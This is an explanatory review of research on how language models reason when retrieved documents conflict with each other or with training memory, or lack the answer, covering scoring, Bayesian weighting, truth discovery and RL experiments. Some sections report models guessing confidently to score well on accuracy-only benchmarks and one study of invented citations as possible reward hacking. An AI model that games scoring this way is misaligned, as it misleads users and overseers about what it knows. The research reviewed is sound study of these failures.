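# How language models reason when evidence conflicts or is missing

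## What counts as conflicting or insufficient evidence

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, now answer many questions from documents such as web pages, medical records and company files. Those documents can contradict each other or what the model learned in training, and they can lack a fact needed to answer the question. How the model responds in these cases matters a good deal, because a wrong answer based on a bad document reads just like a correct one.

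*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, with three one-line documents. One names Bong Joon-ho as the director, another gives his birth year as 1969, and the third says that the film won an award in 2019. The first two together give the answer, and the third is a distraction.

Changing the documents could make the evidence conflicting or insufficient. If the line about Bong's birth gave 1959, it would contradict the memory of any model that had learned the correct year in training. If that line kept 1969 and a fourth document gave 1967, the documents would contradict each other, whatever the model had learned. If the line about Bong's birth were removed, as in one of Chen and colleagues' variants, the remaining documents would still name the right film and the right man, and would contain the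 year 2019, but they would not give his year of birth.

A model's context is everything it can read when it answers, including the question, instructions, documents and search results. Its parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it learned in training and can state without a document. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches for documents and puts them in the context before the model answers. The documents may come from public web pages, private collections or databases of linked facts (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*). One search is often not enough. In an example from Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, someone asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X, and the search finds documents that contain only the server's ID. A search agent is a model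 that chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides when to stop, so it can search again using that ID. Many recent models are also reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and can use it to compare documents.

### Three kinds of conflict

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) classifies conflicts by where the conflicting information comes from, and researchers still use its categories in late 2026.

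In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that Andy Jassy is chief executive of Amazon Web Services, while a document in the context names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. In an inter-context conflict, two or more documents support incompatible answers. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded, even without any documents in the context. The survey attributes this to inconsistent training text, randomness in how models choose words, and later attempts to edit facts inside a model.

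*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied intra-memory conflict, and that context-memory conflict is easier to control because an experimenter can change the context. But inconsistent memory also complicates experiments with documents, because researchers must establish that a model had one stable answer before they can show that a document overrode it.

Developers also use "memory" to mean the notes that many agents store about a user. The model reads these notes as text, so they are part of its context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats a conflict between an agent's stored memory and its written procedures as a special case of inter-context conflict.

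When a document contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, which one the model should trust depends on why they disagree. In the Amazon case, it should trust the document, because the world changed after the training data was collected. If someone has planted a false document about a fact the model learned correctly, the model should rely on its memory. The survey identifies both causes, outdated memory and misinformation, and observes that many proposed remedies push models in opposite directions because their designers did not separate the two. The causes can be hard to tell apart within a single exchange, since in both cases the document disagrees with what the model learned.

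Whether a passage should prevail also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze object that earlier work mostly tested question answering from a passage, and so assumed that the passage should always prevail. That assumption suits a request to summarize a memo, since the summary should report the memo's figures even if they are wrong, but it doesn't suit a request to check the memo for mistakes.

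### Why documents disagree

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses a working definition in which documents conflict if a reader who answers the same question from each document separately gives at least two different answers. For example, a Google search for when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out returned pages supporting 2 July 2011, 17 June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. About a quarter of the unambiguous questions in the paper's collection produced such a disagreement.

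The definition is deliberately looser than logical contradiction, because an answer that only looks different can also mislead a model. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, treats "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" as the same answer to the question of when the Titanic sailed. The paper also found that some conflicts disappear on further reading. Google's short extracts for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles made clear that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. Counts of conflict therefore depend on the definition and on how much of each document the reader sees.

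Cattan and colleagues' main contribution is the claim that the right response depends on why the documents disagree. The table below follows their scheme and adds the case of differing detail from *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and the case of two people named Michael Jordan from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025).

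| Cause of the conflict | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One page dates the release of season 5 of *Prison Break* to 4 April 2017, another to 30 May 2017, the day the season ended | Choose: give the date from the reliable source and leave the false one out |
| Change over time | Pages put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38 | Date: give the newest figure; older ones may appear if labelled as old |
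| Ambiguity in the question | "Michael Jordan" was born in 1963 (the basketball player) or 1956 (the professor) | Disambiguate: give both years, each with its person |
| Different levels of detail | One diagnosis names a broad syndrome, another the specific pathogen | Reconcile: explain that the two are compatible |
| Difference of opinion or of research findings | Sources disagree on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Report both sides neutrally |

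A response that suits one row can be a mistake in another. Cattan and colleagues show a model's answer on *Prison Break* that gives the April date in one sentence and the May date in the next, as if both could be correct. They mark the answer as a failure, even though it contains the correct date, because it tries to reconcile a true source with a false one. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, a model gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources had more than 260. This answer treats an outdated figure as a disagreement between sources. The answer they accept gives 279 as of March 2024 and labels the smaller numbers as older.

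These causes can also occur together. Wang, Prasad and colleagues add to the two Michael Jordans a document with an invented birth year, 1998, and another with no useful information. A system built to settle on one answer will leave out the professor's birth year, while a system built to report every answer will include 1998. Counting documents does not help distinguish the professor's real birth year from the invented one, because each may appear in only one document.

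To separate compatible answers from real disagreement, Cattan and colleagues ask whether one person could reasonably accept all of the answers at once. A person could accept both King Fahd in Saudi Arabia and Atlanta as the world's biggest airport, because King Fahd is the largest by area and Atlanta is the busiest by passengers, but could not accept all of the answers about fasting and diabetes. The distinction is not always clear. They class "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" as a question with several compatible answers because it depends on the city, even though it sounds like a debate. Two annotators labeled the questions separately and discussed every difference, and a third expert reviewed the labels.

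Some conflicts are also hard to see. Yang and colleagues call a conflict explicit if comparing the texts directly reveals it with at most one step of inference, and implicit if finding it takes two or more steps. Suppose one document says Bong was born in 1969 and another mentions that he was forty when *Parasite* came out. A reader has to look up the film's release year and subtract to find the conflict. They use a separate category, inferential conflict, for sources that agree on the facts but reach different conclusions because one contains a reasoning error, as when one of two diagnoses of the same patient misapplies a clinical rule of thumb. The right response is again to choose between the sources, but the reader has to check the argument, and the source's reputation is little help.

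### When a context is sufficient

A document can be relevant to a question without containing the answer, and a search system returns its best matches even when none of them contains it. Relevance is therefore a poor guide to whether a question is answerable. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the definition that much later work starts from. A question *Q* and a context *C* have sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" here means of the right type, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Less formally, the paper says that the context must contain everything necessary for a definitive answer.

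Evidence can be sufficient even if the facts appear in different places, but the text has to include the links between them. For example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. The context would establish that Bob was born in New York if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there.

"Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since no train runs from Texas to France. Context can also be sufficient when the question is ambiguous. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" if it states that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, because it shows which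 answer belongs to which Mia and a reply can cover both.

Contradictory documents can be insufficient for the same reason. If one document gives 1969 as Bong's birth year and another gives 1967, both years are plausible answers, and either one satisfies the formal definition read literally. To close this gap, Joren and colleagues add in their remarks that a context with several plausible answers is sufficient only if it also contains enough information to tell them apart, and that a context may be insufficient because it is "incomplete, inconclusive, or contradictory". Adding a published correction of the 1967 date would make the Bong documents sufficient again.

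Sufficient context can still be wrong. If the only document on Bong's birth gives the wrong year, 1959, the context is sufficient because it supports one definite answer. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow this. A deployed system has no answer key, so it can use a test of sufficiency only if the test needs nothing beyond the question and the context. Answer keys also contain mistakes, which cannot affect a definition that ignores the key. However, a check for sufficiency does not protect against well-written falsehoods.

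The definition also doesn't depend on what a particular model knows. Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly from memory when their context is insufficient. They therefore say that a model should ideally answer correctly whenever its context and parametric knowledge together allow it to, and otherwise abstain by declining to answer or asking for more information.

Later papers tighten the definition in different ways. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) requires the answer to follow by deduction from facts stated in the context, using rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". That would probably exclude the example of Ali's train, where France is nearly certain but not proven. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) start from a proposed answer and ask whether the documents support it, refute it or are insufficient to decide; unresolved conflict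 counts as insufficient. They require the documents to be judged as a set. No single line in the *Parasite* example answers the question, so a system that scored each line separately could not detect whether the lines together answer it.

### What a good answer does, and how researchers score it

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists three things a model should do when its context contradicts its memory: recognize the conflict, locate the conflicting passage, and give a distinct answer for each side. The aim is to let the user choose between the answers, which is sensible unless the evidence already settles the matter. A user who asks for the current number of space station visitors, for example, gains little from an old count that isn't labelled as old. Combined with the work on causes, this means a model should notice the problem,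 locate it, resolve it if the evidence allows, and otherwise state plainly that it cannot be resolved or what is missing.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. It requires an answer key, and it counts abstentions the same as wrong answers. Joren and colleagues therefore sort responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations, by which they mean any wrong answer. Other work also uses "hallucination" for claims that the available evidence does not support, whether or not they are true. The abstention rate is the share of questions the model declines to answer. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions were answerable, since a model can also decline when its input contains the answer.

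Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a system is given 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 48 right. Its coverage is 60%, its selective accuracy is 80%, and its accuracy over all questions is 48%. A second system that answers all 100 and gets 55 right has higher accuracy over all questions, but it gives 45 wrong answers, compared with 12 from the first. Many systems compute a confidence score and answer only when it is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is a good predictor of correctness, raises selective accuracy. Qiu and colleagues instead report "risk", the share of given answers that the documents do not support, so a true answer recalled from memory can still count as a risk.

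Faithfulness measures how well a response matches its documents. Yang and colleagues split a response into single claims and compute the share that the evidence supports. They stress that this score measures grounding, not correctness. If the context contains the altered document, the answer "1959" is fully faithful even though it is false. The true answer, "1969", is unfaithful when the document on Bong's birth has been removed.

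None of these scores would detect the problem with the bad answer on *Prison Break*, which contains the right date and has a source for every sentence. Cattan and colleagues therefore add a score for expected behavior, in which another language model judges whether the response suits the cause of the conflict. Its judgments matched human judgments in 89 of 100 test cases. For questions without a single right answer, Yang and colleagues also estimate how much each document contributed to a response and measure how evenly the contributions are spread.

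## What an ideal reasoner would do, and what training rewards

When documents disagree, a reasoner that knows how reliable they are and whether they are independent can use probability theory to calculate how confident to be in each answer and when abstaining is better than answering. Training does not necessarily teach a model to do either, because it usually rewards right answers rather than well-founded confidence.

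### Weighing sources that disagree

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 for an answer mean a probability of 75%. Each source has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that it would give an answer if that answer were true, divided by the probability that it would give the same answer if it were false. A reasoner starts from the prior odds, those that held before it read anything, and multiplies them by the ratio of each independent source:

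posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of source 1 × ratio of source 2 × …

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at first. Three web pages, each right 80% of the time, give A. One official record, right 95% of the time, gives B. Each page favors A by 4 to 1 (0.8/0.2), and the record favors B by 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05). If the pages are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 to 19, or 64 to 19, in favor of A, which gives A a probability of 77%.

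Suppose instead that all three pages copied one report. The second and third pages would then have repeated the first whether or not it was right, so they add no evidence. The odds for A are 4 to 19, a probability of only 17%. A reasoner that only counts documents would pick A in both cases.

Copying can change the best answer even if it is unlikely. Three independent pages would all be wrong together only 0.8% of the time, while three copies would all be wrong 20% of the time. Averaging over the two possibilities makes B the better answer once the prior chance of copying exceeds about 11%. Small errors in estimating reliability can also change the answer. If the pages are right 70% of the time instead of 80%, the odds against B fall to about 13 to 19, so B leads even if the pages are independent.

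A model's parametric knowledge can serve as the prior odds. If memory favored B by 4 to 1, three independent pages would leave A slightly behind, at 64 to 76. But memory also needs a reliability estimate, which should be low for facts that change. Memory may not be independent of the documents either, since the model may have learned the claim from the same pages during training.

### Estimating reliability and finding copies

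Database researchers studied both problems long before language models existed, under the name "truth discovery". *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because accurate sources agree even without copying, while independent sources seldom make the same set of mistakes.

Finding shared mistakes requires knowing the truth, which in turn requires knowing which sources copied. The paper's method estimates everything together by guessing the true values, using them to score each source and look for copying, reweighting the sources, and repeating. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports that Bayesian methods of this kind make the results significantly more accurate. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes harder cases that remain, such as several sources that all copy one other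 source, or a source that copies through a chain.

These methods work best when each source has answered many questions. A model that reads four documents about one question has no track record for each source, so it must rely on clues like shared wording, dates and citations.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested how well truth discovery works when the sources are language models. Thirteen systems built on only five underlying models answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam. The six systems that ran on Llama 3.2 were right 43% to 49% of the time, while the four that ran on Qwen2.5 were right 76% to 83% of the time. Standard methods that reward agreement ranked the Llama group as the most reliable because its members agreed with each other so often.

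Berti-Equille's method gives each member of a group of *k* near-copies a weight of 1/*k*, so that the group counts as about one vote. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with a simple majority vote to 71.6%, and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000 questions. A variant that looked for shared mistakes failed when the near-copies formed the majority, because their answers then looked correct and they appeared to have no mistakes in common.

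Across 2,852 smaller pools, discounting near-copies helped when the largest group was weaker than the other systems but hurt when that group was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell the two situations apart without an answer key. With just 20 labeled questions, picking the single best system beat every method of combining answers on three of the four benchmarks, so a little outside information about reliability was more useful there than analyzing which systems agreed.

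### When abstaining is better

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If a reasoner's confidence in its best answer is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 points above 75%, and a penalty of 9 points above 90%. If there is no penalty, *t* is 0 and the expected score is *p*, so any guess that could be right is worthwhile. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

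In the example with three independent pages, a reasoner that is 77% confident in A should answer under a penalty of 3 but abstain under a penalty of 9. If the pages are copies, B has a probability of 83%, and the reasoner should answer B under the smaller penalty. The abstention rule depends on accurate confidence. A reasoner that mistook the copies for independent pages would answer A with 77% confidence when its real chance of being right was 17%, and would lose 2.3 points on average under the smaller penalty.

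If one source says Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969 and an equally reliable one says 1967, each year is at most 50% likely, so a reasoner should abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or more. A search agent can also look for more evidence, and a separate stopping theorem covers that choice.

### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. The argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

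In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will produce errors even if that text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier by labeling a statement "valid" when the model gives it a high enough probability. The model is fairly likely to write any false statement that passes this test. The error rate in its own writing is therefore at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections. The first is small when there are many more wrong statements than right ones, as with birthdays. The second is small when the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that claims it makes with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time.

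The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many others are missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model can only guess at the missing facts.

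Later training, called post-training, could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. The second part of the argument is that developers have little reason to teach it. Accuracy scores treat abstaining as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher on a leaderboard than an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6. Search does not remove the problem, because a system that finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing.

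The group's later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds experiments in which two OpenAI models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark.

| SimpleQA result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
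| Right when told always to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (last row), so o4-mini's higher score did not come from greater knowledge.

The same paper tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models (from 49% to 36% for Grok 4), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. In another setup, the researchers instead stated the scoring rule in each question and told the models to choose the better of the two answers where abstaining earned nothing. The safeguard then improved every model's score at every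 penalty.

However, the models did not follow the rule well even when it was stated. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. The paper also acknowledges that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so tests that omit the scoring rule are closer to ordinary use.

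### Objections to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that a transformer, the network behind most language models, can only continue text and has no way to withhold an answer. They say its confidence scores measure how common a pattern was in the training text, not whether the model has learned the fact. If so, new scoring rules could change a model's style but not teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they report that an outside checker prevented all false answers by comparing claims with a structured database and blocking those that failed.

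An outside checker can help, but models also seem to have useful information of their own about whether their answers are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. On SimpleQA, about 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were right when it could abstain freely, compared with about 22% when its instructions told it to guess. This suggests it abstained more often on questions it would have gotten wrong.

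Some theorists claim more broadly that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid this by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It says hallucinations are still avoidable because models can abstain.

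Abstaining to avoid wrong answers could mean withholding many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding when to abstain because it is the same for every answer. In a simulation with good calibration and a typical level of discrimination, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the correct answers.

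AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The simulated model had an AUROC of 0.71, and published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would have to give up about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95. A better scoring rule can change where a model falls on this tradeoff, but the tradeoff improves only if the model gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

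Yona and colleagues therefore recommend a third option besides answering and abstaining, giving the answer with a hedge that matches the model's confidence. In the example of the copied pages, the model could say that B is probably right and mention that several pages give A. Their evidence comes from models that answer from memory. They argue that awareness of uncertainty matters at least as much when a model can search, because the model needs it to decide when to search and how far to trust a document that contradicts its memory.

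Training on human preferences may also encourage confident answers. In much post-training, people compare pairs of responses and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that these judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so changing the benchmarks would not remove this incentive. Some errors have little to do with guessing. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that a model with perfect search results can still misread them or fail to resolve a conflict between them.

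Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximizes accuracy, but they do not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from the reward and how much from lack of knowledge. Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 900 questions about legal cases, scientific papers and medical studies. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. Across twelve openly available model versions, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after.

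That increase fits the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also preregistered a prediction that it would be largest where invention was most tempting, and it was not. Models that simply try harder to follow a request for citations could produce the same results. Naboulsi describes the claim that reward causes the inventions as "possibly, but not proven". Testing it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

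### Reinforcement learning in a world with known odds

The effect of reward on a large model's use of evidence is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how strong the model's prior beliefs are. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by training small models from scratch in a game where they controlled the priors. This let them compare each model with an ideal reasoner before and after RL, but they did not run the experiment Naboulsi asked for, which would vary the penalty for errors.

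In the game, obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each one. A locked chest, for example, might come with a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt always produces the message "nothing", so one failure with the key could be bad luck or a sign that the lock has changed. Similarly, a document that contradicts a model's memory could be mistaken or could report a real change.

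If the lock has changed with probability *ν* before the game starts, then after *k* failures of the key an ideal reasoner's belief that it has changed is

π(*k*) = *ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2^*k*).

With *ν* at 5%, the belief that the lock has been changed rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. As in the earlier odds calculation, the prior odds of 1 to 19 are multiplied by 5 with each failure, because a failure is certain with a changed lock and has a 20% chance with a normal one.

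With one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds about 0.44. An ideal player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

The researchers wrote 9 million games for each set of training data. The scripted player in these games switched tools with a probability equal to its belief instead of always making the best choice, so after two failures it picked up the hammer 57% of the time. The base models learned this behavior almost exactly, putting 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. For rules that appeared often in training, their probabilities were off by less than two percentage points on average.

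RL then rewarded the models for leaving the room within a limited number of steps. This made them more decisive both in sticking with the key and in switching to the hammer, even though the key usually works and so earns most of the rewards. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, the hammer's share fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. When the rules change 30% of the time, a single failure already justifies switching, and the hammer's share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%.

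RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible play. But the models' probabilities no longer matched the ideal beliefs, because the reward depended only on their choices. Kalai and colleagues show a similar change in a large model, GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and less so afterward.

The results so far depended on base models that already tried the hammer fairly often. To make switching rare, the researchers mixed in games by a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times. When the training games showed the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in at most 1 of 232. RL kept rewarding the key, which reduced the small probability that the base models had given the hammer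 by a quarter to a half.

In nearly all of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on either all nine test rules or none of them. It learned this for none of the rules in 138 runs, all nine in 53, and some in 19. In the successful runs, the model seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. In one of these runs, its probability of switching on one rule rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the other tool on that rule during RL.

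Whether a run succeeded depended on how GRPO, the RL method, works. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that group. A group can help the model learn to switch only if at least one of its attempts switches and succeeds.

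Before RL began, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used each base model to calculate the expected number of such successful groups in a run. Across 400 runs, a run with about 35 expected successful groups had a 50% chance of learning to switch. The chance was 10% with about 10 expected groups and 90% with about 80.

The count explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, a run covers only 400 problems. About 5% of the locks have changed, so only about 20 groups could contain a win with the hammer, and 1 of 10 runs succeeded. With the same number of attempts in groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 did. When the 400 problems were shown eight times each, all 10 runs succeeded. For the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times the original budget, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

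### What the small models can and cannot show

The models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and most had 10.7 million. They are useful mainly because the right belief and the right choice are both known exactly. The experiment shows that rewarding outcomes can turn well-calibrated hedging into firm choices, and that the same RL method can make a model more or less responsive to evidence, depending on how often the right response already succeeds.

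This suggests why models might fail to learn to abstain. If a base model almost never abstains when evidence is missing, RL has few abstentions to reinforce, and if abstaining earns no reward, more training will not help. This is an inference from the game, which has no option to abstain. Some newer RL methods do reward abstention directly.

The game is also far simpler than answering from documents. Its language has 108 words and symbols, and the evidence comes from the models' own failed actions. The models never judge a source or check whether one source copied another. All 39 rules in the game have the same structure, which may be why the habit of switching spread to all of them at once.

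The figure of 35 groups is specific to this game and training recipe. In all twelve variations of the recipe that the researchers tried, the number of successful groups predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems. But the number of groups needed varied, and a lower learning rate required two to three times as many. The researchers' combined formula also failed to predict results for model sizes left out of the fit, so it gives no basis for estimating how many groups a large model would need.

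The researchers ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time for rules that its pretraining supported weakly and 74% of the time for rules with strong support. Post-training made it switch more. But the model won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid moves, so the researchers could not run the RL experiment on it.

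## Experiments where a document contradicts what the model learned

Researchers usually study this kind of conflict by creating it themselves. They ask a model a question without any documents and treat its answer as what it learned in training. They then ask the question again with a document that supports a different answer, and count how often the model keeps its first answer, adopts the document's answer or gives a third.

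These experiments commonly report two scores, the memorization ratio and conditional deference. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly from memory. When given altered documents, it keeps 20 of those answers, adopts the document's false answer 50 times and gives some other answer 30 times. The memorization ratio is the share of answers kept from memory, excluding the 30 other answers, so it is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. Conditional deference is the share of all 100 correctly remembered answers that the model replaces with the document's false answer, here 50%. A low memorization ratio is good only if the documents are true.

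### From swapped names to coherent passages

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) started this line of experiments. The researchers used a program to replace every mention of the answer in a passage with another answer, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States entered the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany.

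The tests used T5, an early text-generating model, after further training on one of two sets of questions. The version trained on Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, seldom gave the substituted answer more than half the time and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The version trained on NewsQA, which contains questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied more on memory. As model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training.

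Much of this "memory" came from the extra training on similar questions. In one comparison, the ratio was 27% for test questions whose answers also appeared in the training set and 1.5% for the rest. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported a similar result for models that read several documents at once. Even when every document contained the altered answer, 2% to 15% memorization remained, almost all of it from the extra training. Longpre and colleagues also found that T5 ignored documents more often when its training passages often lacked the answer, so it may have learned that passages were unreliable.

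*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, without training them on the questions. When given documents with one name swapped for another, the models again stuck to what they had learned in training. But swapping a name leaves clues to the original. For example, if "London" replaces "Washington, D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the United States, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument.

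The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer. One passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website and a royal palace as support. A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its false answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own account of what it remembered, because the model had no firm memory for a passage to contradict.

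Coherent false passages produced the opposite result. When the models read only two such passages, the memorization ratio was 4% for ChatGPT and 9% for GPT-4 on questions from PopQA, a set of facts about people, places and works. Because the same models had resisted the swapped names, this is good evidence that crude editing had made models look more resistant to contradicting documents than they were.

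When the context held one passage on each side, the ratios rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. These ratios are weak evidence of the strong confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues describe, because ChatGPT still chose against its memory more often than with it, and a reasoner with a fairly reliable memory should side with it when the passages are evenly balanced. Better evidence of bias is that GPT-4 kept its remembered answer half the time against two false passages and one supporting passage. The order of the passages also changed the ratios, an effect unrelated to belief. The ratio for PaLM 2, a Google model, was 39% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72% when it came second.

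### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

Most early experiments gave a false document to a model that remembered the correct answer, as *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) points out. In practice, developers often add documents to correct what a model has wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, removed answers that did not contradict the document, and then supplied a real passage containing the correct answer. For example, a model that named malaria as the disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 received a passage reporting that he had cholera.

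Across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases when shown real documents that contradicted them. The researchers conclude that models seldom ignore real documents, in contrast to Longpre and colleagues' findings. However, comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of swapped names, because the models here were also newer, had no special training on the questions, and had learned wrong answers, which may be easier to override. Xie and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of false passage is better evidence about that effect.

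When a document contradicted their original wrong answer, Llama2-7B and Mixtral switched to the correct answer about 77% of the time on average. In about 21% of cases, they misread the document and switched to a different wrong answer, which was roughly ten times as common as keeping the original mistake.

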